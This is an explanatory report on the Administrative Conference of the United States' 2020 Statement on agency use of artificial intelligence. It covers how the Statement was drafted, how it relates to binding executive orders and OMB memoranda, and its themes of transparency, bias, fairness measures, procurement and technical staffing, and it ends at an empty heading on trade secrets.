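# The Administrative Conference's 2020 statement on agency use of artificial intelligence

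## How the statement was made and what force it has

Statement #20, *Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, is a ten-page document in which the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS, or the Conference) lists issues that federal agencies should consider when they adopt, buy, change or monitor AI systems. The Conference adopted it in December 2020 and published it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on 22 January 2021. The Statement is advice that no agency has to follow, and it leaves many hard questions for each agency to answer.

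The Conference is an independent federal agency. Congress authorized it in 1964 to study the procedures other agencies use to write regulations, decide individual cases such as benefit claims, and enforce the law. It can suggest improvements but cannot impose them. In *Algorithm versus Algorithm*, a seminar at Harvard, the law professor Cary Coglianese (2021) likened it to a think tank inside the government.

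According to ACUS, the Conference has up to 101 members. The President appoints the chair, with the Senate's consent, and ten others who sit with the chair on a governing Council. The heads of other agencies designate up to 50 senior officials, and up to 40 more members are academics, practicing lawyers and other private experts. Only the chair is paid. The full membership, called the Assembly, usually meets each June and December to vote on what the Conference adopts. Officials from the agencies that receive the advice therefore help to write it and can hold about half of the votes, which probably makes the advice more practical but may also make it less demanding.

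Much of the AI in question is machine learning, in which a computer finds patterns in data instead of following rules written by hand. In an ordinary statistical model, an analyst picks the variables that seem to matter and the form of the equation that joins them. In machine learning, as Coglianese explained it, people still set the objective and train the algorithm, but the algorithm searches for the pattern largely on its own. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, for example, uses such a system to code reports of workplace injuries. These systems are somewhat opaque, since officials may be unable to explain the results in ordinary causal language. Agencies are generally expected under administrative law to give reasons for what they do, so opacity matters more to them than to, say, a retailer predicting sales.

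### From two reports to a vote

The research came from two reports the Conference had commissioned. The law professors David Freeman Engstrom, Daniel Ho and Catherine Sharkey and the California Supreme Court justice Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar wrote *Government by Algorithm* (February 2020). Nearly half of the agencies surveyed for it had used or tried AI tools. Coglianese's *A Framework for Governmental Use of Machine Learning* (December 2020) addressed when an agency should let such tools assist or replace human judgment.

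Mark Thomson, the Conference's deputy research director, and John Cooney, a senior fellow there, described the drafting in a 2021 essay for The Regulatory Review, *Using Artificial Intelligence in Administrative Agencies*. They recalled that a committee of dozens of members, joined by experts from universities and the private sector, met four times and worked through several drafts. It was an ad hoc committee, which the chair may set up for a single project with the Council's approval.

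The project's web page, ACUS's *Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), has agendas for meetings on 23 October, 9 November and 4 December 2020, and drafts dated 6, 20 and 30 November. There was also a fourth meeting, for which the page has no agenda. It probably took place soon after 20 November, since the first and last drafts came out three and four days before a meeting. This was quick work, with less than eight weeks between the first listed meeting and the final vote. The final version of Coglianese's report is dated 8 December, after the last listed meeting, so the committee must have relied on an earlier draft of the report. All three drafts of the statement are titled "Draft Statement", so the committee had chosen the form by early November, well before it finished the text.

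Ten people sent written comments. Seven belonged to the Conference, including its acting chairman, Matthew Wiener, and three wrote as members of the public. Jeffrey Lubbers was a special counsel, an unpaid adviser who may speak in plenary session but not vote. Lubbers (2020), in *Comment from Special Counsel Jeffrey S. Lubbers*, made four short points on 11 December. Two concerned wording; he said he had never heard of the US Digital Service and wanted the draft to explain which part of government it belonged to.

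Lubbers also asked how the Paperwork Reduction Act affected data collection. The Act generally requires an agency to get clearance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) before it puts the same questions to ten or more people, so an agency that lacks good training data may be unable to collect it without clearance. Finally, he asked whether inspectors general count as internal or external overseers. These watchdogs sit inside an agency but report to both its head and Congress, so they do not clearly fit a scheme that divides oversight into internal and external.

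The Assembly adopted the Statement and six recommendations at its 73rd plenary session, held online on 16 and 17 December 2020 (ACUS 2020). The bylaws then in force dated from July 2019 and are reprinted in the papers for ACUS's *77th Plenary Session* (2022). They set the quorum at a majority of the members, opened the sessions to the public, and gave priority to amendments members submitted in writing beforehand. They also barred members from voting on a proposed recommendation if it stemmed from a study they had worked on as consultants to the Conference. This rule matters because the Conference draws some of its consultants from its own members. Coglianese, for example, was a public member when he gave his seminar in March 2021.

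The adopted text has nine headings: transparency, harmful bias, technical capacity, obtaining AI systems, data, privacy, security, decisional authority (how much of a decision an agency leaves to an AI system) and oversight. Thomson and Cooney say that the Conference identified risks under each heading and suggested ways to reduce them. This account of the contents relies mainly on their essay, along with the Conference's press release and project summary and the passages of the Statement that the Conference quoted or cited in 2024. Thomson and Cooney wrote in their own names, but they were insiders, so their essay is better evidence of what the drafters intended than of how useful the Statement is.

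### Statements and recommendations

The Conference has issued hundreds of recommendations since 1968 but only 20 statements, by the count on its page *Recommendations*. There it defines statements as expressing its views on a matter "without making a formal recommendation". They typically set out issues, conclusions from a study, or comments. Both kinds of document go through a committee and then the Assembly, and neither binds anyone, but for recommendations the chair and staff work to persuade agencies to carry them out.

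The 2019 bylaws do not define a Conference statement. Their term "separate statement" refers to a written dissent that a member may attach to a recommendation. The distinction between a statement and a recommendation therefore rests on the Conference's practice and its own description of that practice.

Statements and recommendations differ little in substance. Recommendation 2020-1, which the Assembly adopted at the same session, urges agencies to consider having rules about how they make rules, and it lists subjects for those rules to cover without prescribing any particular procedure. It could almost have been labeled a statement. The AI Statement also suggests ways to reduce the risks, in addition to naming issues. Coglianese called it "an actual statement, set of recommendations if you will", which is loose but understandable, and the Conference's website files the adopted text under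 "Final Recommendation". The label still has some effect, because an agency can carry out a recommendation or decline to, and others can check which it did. It is harder to say what would count as carrying out a list of considerations.

### The rules that do bind agencies

Two weeks before the vote, on 3 December 2020, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13960, *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government* (2020). Unlike the Statement, the order uses mandatory language, saying that agencies "shall adhere" to nine principles. These require, among other things, that agencies' AI be lawful, accurate, secure, understandable and regularly monitored, and that its benefits significantly outweigh its risks.

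A council of agency information officers had 60 days to set the format for an inventory of the AI applications that each agency runs or plans. Agencies then had 180 days to compile their inventories, which they must renew every year. Within another 120 days, they had to draw up plans to fix or retire any application that did not comply, and had to publish the inventories as far as was legal and practical.

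The order does not cover the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the independent regulatory commissions, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, or AI inside common commercial products like word processors. A President can hold agencies to the order, but it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. A person who loses a benefit because of a faulty algorithm therefore cannot sue under it, though other laws may help.

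Later in December 2020, Congress passed the AI in Government Act, which directs OMB to advise agencies on removing barriers to AI use while protecting civil rights and liberties, and on best practices for finding and reducing harmful bias. The Act binds OMB, which in turn writes the instructions that agencies have to follow. In its current instructions, Memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025, OMB told agencies that they "must follow" the requirements in the appendix. The memorandum also covers the independent regulatory commissions. It replaced a Biden-era memorandum, M-24-10, but kept much of it, as Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* found. Agencies must apply risk controls to "high-impact" uses, which include some medical devices and biometric identification. They can waive a control if they think an application needs an exemption, but they now have to disclose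 the waiver publicly.

M-25-21 appears to remain in force. OMB relied on it in its December 2025 memorandum on buying language models, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), and again in its instructions for agencies' latest inventories, *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026). Those instructions also cite the 2020 executive order and the Advancing American AI Act. The advocacy group Public Citizen points out that Congress made the inventories a statutory duty through that act in December 2022.

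An agency deciding today what it must do about AI would therefore start with OMB's memorandum. The Statement can help the agency think through matters that the binding rules leave to its discretion, but only as much as a general list can.

### The case for generality

Thomson and Cooney acknowledged that some readers would want more precise guidance than the statement gives about right and wrong uses of particular tools. The committee deliberately declined to provide it.

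They argued that AI tools change so fast that advice about specific practices or technologies would soon be out of date, whereas principles such as transparency, accountability and reason-giving would stay relevant. The record since then partly supports them. When the Conference adopted detailed advice on AI in law enforcement in December 2024, it relied on M-24-10, a companion memorandum about acquiring AI, and President Biden's Executive Order 14110. Within four months, none of the three was in force, but the cause was a change of president, mostly unrelated to the technology. Meanwhile, one specific instruction from 2020, the annual inventory, is still in force six years later, because an agency can list its uses of AI whatever the tools are. Since the Conference's work is entirely about procedure, it can still give specific procedural advice, and the argument only counts against advice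 tied to a technology.

General principles also last partly because they leave many questions open. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reported mounting concern that AI could make agency decisions harder to explain and defend while the Trump administration pursues deregulation. The principle at stake is reason-giving, which the Statement already included in 2020. An agency lawyer deciding how much to disclose about the use of AI in a new regulation would agree with that principle but still need to know what satisfies it.

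The essay next argues that agencies have different priorities and constraints and use AI for different purposes, so one may reasonably stress considerations that another plays down. This is true, and uses range from sorting injury reports to deciding whom to investigate, but these differences don't make common rules impossible. Executive Order 13960 applied the same nine principles to most civilian agencies, and M-25-21 handles awkward cases by letting agencies waive a control and disclose the waiver. The Conference could similarly have set a default and listed reasons for departing from it.

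In discussing decisional authority, the Statement warns that staff may hand too much responsibility to an AI tool or trust it too much, and that the public may react badly when a machine makes certain decisions. It gives no test for when an agency has delegated too much, and it does not weigh these risks against efficiency or predictability. Thomson and Cooney's last argument is that this balance is a policy question for each agency.

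This restraint is sensible for an advisory body that doesn't answer to voters, and it is the most persuasive part of their case. But the executive order shows that agencies need not each make these policy choices separately, because the President set one balance for nearly all of them when he required benefits that "significantly outweigh" risks. Some useful advice also involves little balancing. Whether to tell a company that an algorithm helped trigger an investigation of it is a fairly narrow procedural question, and a body of administrative-law experts is well placed to answer it.

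The remaining objection is a demand for procedural advice about particular tasks, and the Conference later supplied a good deal of that advice.

### From general issues to particular uses

Recommendation 2021-1 dealt with mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments on proposed regulations. Before an agency adopts a regulation, it usually has to publish a proposal and consider the public's comments, a procedure known as notice and comment. Coglianese cited one Federal Communications Commission rule, about net neutrality, that drew 22 million comments. In 2022 the Conference turned to automated legal guidance, the tools agencies use to answer the public's questions about the law (Recommendation 2022-3). In 2023 it took up algorithmic tools for retrospective review, in which an agency reviews its existing regulations to see which need changing (Recommendation 2023-3).

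Recommendation 2024-5, on algorithmic tools in regulatory enforcement, builds on the Statement. ACUS's *Adoption of Recommendations* (2024) presents the Statement as the Conference's general guidance on when and how to use such tools, and the three recommendations from 2021 to 2023 as later, more specific advice. It quotes the Statement on the promise of cheaper and more consistent decisions and on the worry about displacing human discretion. It also cites the Statement for the risks that a system may encode harmful biases and spread them at scale, and that staff may cede too much authority to the system.

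The opening paragraph of the 2024 recommendation could have come from the Statement itself. Agencies should consider whether a tool will promote accuracy, worsen bias, produce output that officials can explain, shift decisions to automated systems, and so on. After that the advice becomes more definite:

- Staff who rely on a tool's output should have training in its limits.
- When an agency notifies a company or person of an action it took in an investigation, inspection, audit or prosecution, it should specify whether an algorithmic tool provided a "meaningful basis" for that action.
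- Agencies should list on their websites the tools that they meaningfully use to look for violations, with the sources and nature of the data behind them.
- People should have an effective way to complain about a tool or its results.

An outsider could check compliance with most of these, but could hardly check compliance with a duty to consider. They are still weaker than they look, because the duties to disclose depend on the word "meaningful", which the Conference did not define and a reluctant agency could read narrowly. Even so, the recommendation names no product or technique, so it would apply to a tool that did not exist in 2024. Thomson and Cooney overlook that guidance can be specific and still last in this way.

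The Conference has since treated AI mostly as one part of other subjects. In the operative paragraphs on investigative procedures in ACUS's *Adoption of Recommendations* (2025), it mentions AI only once, asking agencies to cover AI in the manuals that guide their enforcement staff, consistent with Recommendation 2024-5. None of the four recommendations from January 2026, in ACUS's *Adoption of Recommendations* (2026), is about AI, although a footnote to the one on temporary rules cites the 2023 advice on retrospective review. The Conference adopted four more in June 2026, on subjects such as [communication between agencies and the drafting of regulatory preambles](#). Judging by the titles in ACUS's notice of their adoption (2026), none of these is about AI either.

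Outside the plenary sessions, the Conference runs a roundtable where agency officials share their experience with AI, according to ACUS's *Artificial Intelligence*. Notice & Comment's *ACUS Update* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the Conference advertised for a consultant to conduct a new study of how agencies process public comments, including how they buy and use AI to receive, analyze and answer them. The consultant is to take part in a plenary session in December 2027 or June 2028.

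## Transparency, explanation and harmful bias

Transparency and harmful bias are two of the Statement's nine headings. Explainability has no heading of its own, so the Conference presumably treated it as part of transparency. In their essay for The Regulatory Review, Thomson and Cooney warn that public decisions may become more opaque when agencies rely on tools they cannot adequately explain.

Transparency can mean three things. An agency can disclose that it uses a system and how it built the system. It can explain how the system works in general, such as what data it uses and which factors usually matter most. It can also explain a single decision, such as why a tool scored one disability claim as weak. An agency may do one of these without the others. For example, it could publish all its code and still be unable to tell a claimant why she lost, or it could give her a clear reason without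 releasing the code.

### Source code and explanation

Ideally, an explanation of a decision would cover the inputs, the output and the main factors behind it. In *Government by Algorithm*, Engstrom, Ho and colleagues (2020) doubted that agencies can always give such an explanation when they use machine learning. Even a system's engineers may not know which features of the data produced a result, and the patterns the system finds may not match any common-sense idea of how the world works. Source code is of limited help because it mainly describes how the system learns. The learned patterns are stored in the model's parameters, often a very long list of numbers that mean nothing individually.

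One response is to supplement a partial explanation of a decision with a system-level account of the data, the modeling choices and the factors that generally drive the predictions. But the factors that usually matter may not be the ones that mattered to the person asking. Another response is to use simpler models, for example by capping the number of variables or banning deep learning. Engstrom and colleagues warned that this can reduce accuracy, and that with a cruder tool the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) might prosecute firms unduly and waste its investigators' time. The loss will vary by task, and an agency can measure it by building both kinds of model and comparing their errors. If the simple model does nearly as well, there is little reason to use the opaque one for decisions that the agency has to justify.

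Analysts also have techniques for probing a complex model, some of which Coglianese describes in *A Framework for Governmental Use of Machine Learning*. They can shuffle the values of one variable among the cases and measure how much worse the predictions get. If the predictions get much worse, the model relies heavily on that variable. Another technique estimates how much each variable contributed to a single prediction, which comes closest to explaining one decision. But it explains only how the model calculated the result. A claimant could learn that her age lowered her score and still not know whether the law allows the agency to consider age.

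### Openness and gaming

Openness suits some government tasks better than others. Engstrom and colleagues thought that publishing everything about a tool might make sense for disability or veterans' benefits, where mistakes are very harmful and applicants have less scope to game it.

In enforcement, disclosing how a tool works can help people evade it. The SEC has a tool that reads Form ADV, a disclosure form for investment advisers, and predicts which advisers deserve closer scrutiny. An adviser who knew which phrases raised the score could drop them without changing its conduct. Large firms employ analysts who can work out those phrases even if the SEC doesn't publish them, so the tool may end up catching mostly small firms.

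An agency can make a tool harder to game by adding complexity or randomness, or by changing the model periodically, but these measures also make the tool harder to explain. It can also base the tool on traits that people cannot readily change. That advice is in tension with discrimination law, since race and sex are such traits.

Agencies may have good reason to keep a tool's details secret, but rarely its existence. The SEC could disclose that it scores Form ADV filings, and what data it uses, without revealing which phrases affect the score. In Recommendation 2024-5, the Conference takes roughly this approach by asking agencies to list their enforcement tools and describe the data behind them. In 2020 many agencies did not disclose even this much, and contractors' trade secrets can restrict disclosure further.

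### Court review of enforcement choices

People who suspect that an enforcement tool is unfair will have trouble getting a court to review it. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Food and Drug Administration had refused a request from prisoners facing lethal injection to act against the use of the drugs involved. The Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review a decision not to enforce the law, unless Congress set a standard for the decision or the agency has abandoned its duties altogether. Judges are poorly placed to second-guess how an agency uses its limited resources. A company can still contest a fine, but it usually cannot make the agency justify investigating it rather than a rival.

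AI could strengthen or weaken this rule, according to Engstrom and colleagues. An opaque model makes enforcement choices even harder for judges to assess. But a model also puts into code priorities that were previously scattered among many employees' judgments, which gives a court something definite to examine. Some tools might count as "rules" that require notice and comment. The report suggested that Congress or the courts could relax *Chaney* and offered a way to involve the public earlier.

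An enforcement tool typically scores each firm between 0 and 1 and flags it as high risk if the score exceeds a threshold the agency sets. A lower threshold catches more violators but also flags more innocent firms. The choice depends on whether it is worse to miss a violator or to flag an innocent firm, and people can have sensible views about that without understanding the model. Engstrom and colleagues proposed using the threshold to decide when a tool must go through notice and comment. They also mentioned a cruder test based on whether staff have to use the tool.

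The proposal has a practical problem, which the report recognized in discussing notice and comment generally. The SEC trains its model on past referrals to its enforcement staff, and the pool of referrals keeps growing. The public might comment on one version of the model and be subject to another, in which a threshold of 0.8 produces a different mix of errors. The agency would do better to ask the public about the errors themselves, such as how many needless inspections are acceptable for each extra violator found. It could then adjust the threshold whenever it retrained the model.

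### Design and testing as a reason

Coglianese thinks the law requires less of agencies than all this suggests. He distinguishes "fishbowl transparency", letting the public see information and meetings, from "reasoned transparency", giving reasons. Fishbowl transparency has never been absolute, since the Freedom of Information Act exempts some law-enforcement strategies and trade secrets. He argues that an agency can give reasons by explaining in general terms what it designed an algorithm to do and showing that the algorithm does it. Similarly, an official who penalizes a food company for storing food too warm has to know that the thermometer is accurate, but needn't know how it works.

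Coglianese reaches a similar conclusion about due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts weigh the private interests at stake, the risk of error and the burden on the government. A tool that makes fewer mistakes at lower cost does well on this test. He adds that the agency may need to let affected people question the design, such as through public comments or hearings. At his Harvard seminar, Coglianese (2021) said more simply that the agency designed the tool for a purpose and tested it, and "that is the reason an outcome has come about".

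Showing that a tool is accurate does not explain an individual's result. A thermometer measures the quantity that the rule regulates, and a regulated company can check the reading with a second thermometer. A benefits tool may instead predict a claimant's eligibility from patterns in other people's cases. If tests show that it is right 95 times in 100, the agency has a good reason to adopt it, but the claimant cannot tell whether hers is one of the wrong cases, or which fact she should dispute. Coglianese answers that people are black boxes too, and that judges' stated reasons may be rationalizations. He is probably right about the psychology, but even an insincere written reason gives the losing party something to challenge on appeal.

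In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court reviewed a trial court's use of COMPAS, a commercial risk score that does not rely on machine learning, in sentencing Eric Loomis. It let the company keep its method secret and held that it was enough for Loomis to be able to check his own data. Coglianese cites the case in support of his view. In *Procurement as Policy*, Mulligan and Bamberger (2019) found it shocking that the courts could not determine at any stage how the score took account of gender. When Loomis asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case, the federal government conceded that the use of gender was "a serious constitutional question". It nevertheless argued against hearing the case because nobody knew how COMPAS used gender, which Loomis could not have learned by checking his own data.

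Coglianese is probably right about what most courts will accept when a tool only directs investigators to a target, because the agency still has to prove the violation with other evidence. His argument is weaker when a tool decides a claim, because the claimant wants to know why she was turned down, and testing shows only that the agency was reasonable to use the tool.

### Sources of bias

Bias can enter a system in several ways, and each needs a different remedy. The simplest way is through unrepresentative data. If developers train a face recognition system mostly on lighter-skinned faces, it may do worse on darker-skinned ones.

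*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial products that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. All three were wrong less than 1% of the time for lighter-skinned men but 21% to 35% of the time for darker-skinned women. The paper also found that 79.6% of the people in one standard collection of test photographs, and 86.2% in another, had lighter skin. Such a collection can hide a serious failure, because a product that erred on 1% of lighter faces and 30% of darker ones would show an overall error of only about 5% on the second collection.

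Thomson and Cooney used this study in 2021 to show why agencies needed to take care. The study is now mainly of historical interest because its error rates are for products from 2018 or earlier. It also tested how well those products guessed gender, while border officers need something closer to matching a traveler to a passport photograph.

Bias can also come from linking records, because some databases cover certain groups more fully than others. Engstrom and colleagues gave the example of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that draws on records from programs for people with low incomes. The political scientist Virginia Eubanks argues that the tool disproportionately rates poor families as high risk because it lacks comparable data on wealthy ones, who pay privately for drug treatment or counseling. The Internal Revenue Service's fraud-detection program, which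 uses prison data among other sources, might have a similar problem, though the researchers found this hard to assess.

An AI system may copy human bias. Patent examiners tend to neglect earlier inventions described outside patents, and a search tool trained on their work may do the same. Training it on more of their decisions won't help, since those would reflect the same habit.

None of the agencies that Engstrom and colleagues examined had a systematic way to check its tools for bias. Coglianese is more hopeful, because one algorithm is easier to audit and retrain than two million federal employees. When researchers found racial bias in an algorithm for allocating health care, for example, they quickly built a prototype that corrected it. But an agency gets this advantage only if someone runs the audit and decides what would count as fair.

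### Conflicting measures of fairness

That decision is difficult even when the data are perfect. Suppose an agency uses a tool to look for fraud among 1,000 people in each of two groups. The true rate of fraud is 50% in group A and 20% in group B. In both groups, the tool flags 80% of the people who committed fraud and 20% of those who did not.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 500 | 200 |
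| True cases flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Other people | 500 | 800 |
| Other people wrongly flagged | 100 | 160 |
| Total flags | 500 | 320 |
| Share of flags that are right | 80% | 50% |

Innocent people in both groups have the same 20% chance of being flagged, so the tool is fair by one measure. But 80% of flags in group A are correct, compared with only 50% in group B, so it is unfair by another. An investigator who trusts all flags equally will trust those from group B too much.

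The tool's flags are less reliable for Group B because true cases are rarer there. The tool flags 80% of true cases and 20% of innocent people. Group A has equal numbers of each, so four out of five flags are correct. Group B has four innocent people for every true case, so only half of the flags are correct.

The agency could raise the threshold for group B until 80% of its flags were right. The tool might then catch 120 of the 200 true cases there and wrongly flag 30 people. But it would catch 60% of the fraud in group B, compared with 80% in group A, and an innocent person in group A would be about five times as likely to be flagged. When the groups' true fraud rates differ, no tool that makes false flags can equalize all three measures unless it catches no fraud.

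COMPAS led to a dispute of this kind. Coglianese recounts that ProPublica's journalists collected scores for more than 10,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and found that black defendants were twice as likely as white defendants to be wrongly labeled high-risk. A tool can produce that gap even if its high-risk labels are equally reliable for both groups, so the finding shows unfairness by one measure but not necessarily by others. Agencies also rarely know each group's true violation rate. If inspectors have always checked one group more closely, their records will show more violations by that group even if both groups behave the same way.

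### Race and sex as inputs

Hiding race and sex from a model often fails to prevent bias, because a model with many variables can infer these traits from the others. An address, for example, may reveal race. Engstrom and colleagues reported that this problem had led more researchers to support "fairness through awareness", in which developers use the protected traits to detect and correct bias.

Awareness carries legal risks, however. The constitutional guarantee of equal protection limits how far the government can treat people differently by race or sex. In 2003 the Supreme Court allowed the University of Michigan's law school to consider race flexibly, but struck down the university's practice of giving some undergraduate applicants 20 points out of 150 based on race. Engstrom and colleagues asked which of these two approaches a model with 1,000 variables resembles. The question has since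 become harder for agencies, because in 2023 the Court ruled against even flexible consideration of race in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The law on sex is less clear. The Wisconsin court in *Loomis* accepted the use of gender because it made the score more accurate, but states and localities were still split on the practice in 2020.

Coglianese expects few successful challenges. An agency uses a machine learning system for a neutral goal such as finding fraud, and nobody can readily see how the system uses race, so a plaintiff will struggle to prove intentional or categorical discrimination. By this reasoning, an agency is safer in court the less anyone understands its tool. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the probing techniques he describes, because if shuffling the race variable changes a model's predictions, a plaintiff has evidence that race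 mattered.

It is probably safest to keep race out of the model and use it only to compare error rates afterwards, since measuring errors treats nobody differently. Setting a separate threshold for group B, as in the example above, would be much harder to defend if the groups were racial.

### Disparate impact since 2025

Discrimination law has also covered some unintentional harm. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a practice that looks neutral can be unlawful if it harms one group more than others without adequate justification. The doctrine fits algorithmic bias well because developers seldom intend the bias.

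The federal government has largely turned against the disparate impact doctrine since 2025. In April 2025 an executive order told agencies to stop relying on it in enforcing discrimination law, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The Transportation Department announced in June 2026 that it was rescinding part of its rules (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026). The Education Department followed in July, without taking public comment. In August the Federal Trade Commission abandoned disparate impact cases, arguing that they exceed its authority and effectively require companies to make decisions based on race (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*).

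In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went further, arguing that disparate impact doctrine, as courts now interpret it, is unconstitutional even under Title VII, the main employment discrimination statute. Law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson replied that the opinion misdescribes how the standard of proof works and misreads the statute, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). Workers can still sue because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and the opinion does not repeal that law.

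The change matters more under Title VI, which covers programs that receive federal money, such as schools. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals cannot sue to enforce its disparate-impact rules, so they relied on federal agencies for enforcement, and several of those agencies have stopped.

Neither title offers much to someone unintentionally harmed by a federal agency's own benefits tool, and equal protection claims against the federal government require proof of intent. Such a person might argue that the agency violated general administrative law by arbitrarily ignoring the tool's unequal effects. In 2020, Engstrom and colleagues considered it an open question whether courts would hear that claim. Agencies still have reason to compare error rates between groups, because Executive Order 13960 requires their AI to be accurate, and a tool can be accurate on average but very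 inaccurate for some groups.

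## Technical capacity, procurement, data, privacy and security

Five of the Statement's nine headings concern what an agency needs to use AI well, from technical staff to secure data. The Conference's best evidence on this in 2020 was probably the survey in *Government by Algorithm*.

### The 2019 survey

Engstrom and colleagues started from the Conference's directory of roughly 300 federal agencies, bureaus and offices. They dropped 21 military and intelligence organizations and those with fewer than 400 employees, leaving 142. They made exceptions for four smaller bodies that particularly interested them. One was the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which is odd because the survey otherwise excluded intelligence organizations.

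The researchers tried sending officials a questionnaire but found web searches more reliable. Between January and August 2019 they searched for each agency's name together with "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning", read at least the first three pages of results, and then searched the agency's own website. They also used press releases, congressional testimony and academic studies. They defined a use case as any instance in which an agency had deployed, or considered deploying, machine learning for a core function.

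*Government by Algorithm* identified 157 use cases at 64 agencies, or 45% of the agencies surveyed. Only 53 use cases, about a third, were in full use. The rest were plans or pilots, so some of the 64 agencies may have had nothing in operation.

A few agencies accounted for most of the activity, though the report gives inconsistent figures for their share. It attributes 70% of the use cases to about 7% of agencies, which would be ten. But the ten agencies in its ranking, led by the Office of Justice Programs with 12 and the SEC with 10, had only 77 use cases in total, or 49%. The higher figure probably counts whole departments, such as Health and Human Services with 19.

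Agency staff had built 53% of the tools. Commercial contractors supplied 33%, and the other 14% came from non-commercial sources such as universities and prize competitions.

The team's computer scientists also rated how advanced each tool was. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, rated low, and some uses of deep learning rated high. The scientists put 12% of the tools in the top category but found too little public documentation to rate 61%. The top category made up 31% of the tools they could rate, so the 12% figure is a poor measure of the government's technical ability. The lack of documentation is more worrying, because it left specialists unable to find out what kind of system most of these tools were.

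The survey could find only public information, so it would record no use at an agency that hadn't disclosed its tools. It might also count an agency that called ordinary statistics "machine learning" in a press release, although the researchers tried to screen out such cases. They also had trouble separating research from practical use.

### The 2025 inventories

The annual inventories that agencies must now compile give much larger numbers. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted more than 3,600 use cases at 41 agencies in 2025, up from 710 at 21 agencies in 2023. The 2025 figure is about 23 times the 157 counted in 2019, but the two counts measure different things.

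| | 2019 survey | 2025 inventories |
|---|---|---|
| Who counted | Outside researchers | The agencies themselves |
| Evidence | Public documents | What each office knows and chooses to list |
| Technology | Machine learning only | Whatever each agency considers reportable AI |
| Agencies | 64 of 142, with many bureaus counted separately | 41, mostly whole departments and independent agencies |
| Use cases | 157 | More than 3,600 |

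The drop from 64 agencies to 41 doesn't mean that fewer agencies use AI. For example, the Food and Drug Administration counted as a separate agency in 2019 but now reports as part of its department.

Self-reporting can make the total too high or too low. Brookings found that some agencies listed statistical programming languages such as R as use cases, occasionally several times, while others left them out. Some listed the same tool once for each office that used it. But the Defense Department and some intelligence agencies are exempt from reporting, and no agency has to report research or national security uses. Offices also disagree about risk. Two parts of the Justice Department apparently listed the same tool for predicting whether prisoners will reoffend, but only one called it high-impact.

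Comparing one inventory with another is safer, and it shows that reported use grew fivefold in two years. Some of the growth is probably better reporting, because OMB clarified its instructions in both 2024 and 2025. The inventories have also not solved the documentation problem of 2019, since more than 85% of the high-impact tools operating in 2025 lacked some of the information OMB requires about risk controls.

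### Building or buying

An agency can build a tool with its own staff or buy one. Buying works well when the agency can easily check the quality of what it gets. Engstrom and colleagues say that contracting out makes more sense for police cars than for police officers, whose work involves discretion. By that reasoning, contracting out is riskier for a tool that helps decide disability claims than for a database upgrade, because whoever writes the tool's code has to make legal judgments.

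The Social Security Administration's Insight software checks draft disability decisions for more than 30 kinds of error. For example, a draft might find that a claimant has a certain impairment and then suggest a job that the impairment rules out. To write a check for this, a programmer has to understand how disability law relates impairments to jobs. Kurt Glaze, the lawyer turned programmer who built Insight, chose the warnings he would have wanted as an adjudicator. A contractor's engineers could learn the same law, but they would have to keep asking the agency's lawyers about it and might not know which questions to ask.

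In-house staff can also update an enforcement tool as soon as investigators discover a new kind of fraud, without renegotiating a contract, and they have fewer conflicts of interest. For example, the contractor that built a classification tool for the Patent and Trademark Office advertises that experience when it sells services to patent applicants.

The argument for buying AI rather than building it is that private firms can pay for scarce talent and often work more cheaply. This argument has become stronger since 2020, because few agencies could train a large language model themselves. According to Brookings, contractors helped develop 72% of the deployed tools in the 2025 inventories, while contracting and in-house work were about equally common among tools not yet deployed. Brookings suggests that agencies may be getting better at building and so doing more new projects in-house, or that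 they can build prototypes but struggle to scale them up. A simpler explanation is that commercial products arrive finished and spend less time as pilots. The figures cover only the 1,600 or so use cases whose entries describe how they were developed, which is fewer than half.

An agency that buys a tool still needs technical staff to test it and notice when it stops working. It also helps if the developers work near the users. The Board of Veterans' Appeals kept technologists from the US Digital Service, a government team that helps agencies with software, on site while they built its case-management system. The official who helped oversee the project feared that otherwise they would deliver a system two years later that nobody used.

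### Pay and hiring

Civil service law caps salaries, and agencies cannot offer stock. Brookings puts starting pay at grade GS-12, a common level for technical jobs, at around $100,000 and the top of the ordinary pay scale at just under $190,000. This is good pay by government standards. Brookings's interviews suggested that the lack of promotions was a bigger problem than pay, because technologists often have to move sideways to another agency or leave.

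Hiring is also slow, especially for jobs that need a security clearance. In 2019 the Office of Personnel Management created a "data scientist" job title and let agencies hire IT staff directly if they could show a severe shortage. About a third of job postings that mention AI offered expedited hiring, compared with 17% of other technical postings.

Of the more than 56,000 technical jobs that the government has advertised since 2016, just over 1,600 mentioned AI. There were 318 such postings in 2024, after the Biden administration began a hiring drive, but only 160 for full-time roles requiring AI expertise from the start of 2025 to March 2026. Many of the people hired in the drive were probably still on probation, and so easier to dismiss, when the Trump administration cut the workforce in early 2025, but it is unclear how many left. Postings are only a rough guide to hiring, and some for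 AI work don't mention AI.

Pay caps can therefore push an agency towards buying AI systems while leaving it with too few people to evaluate them.

### Trade secrets and contract terms

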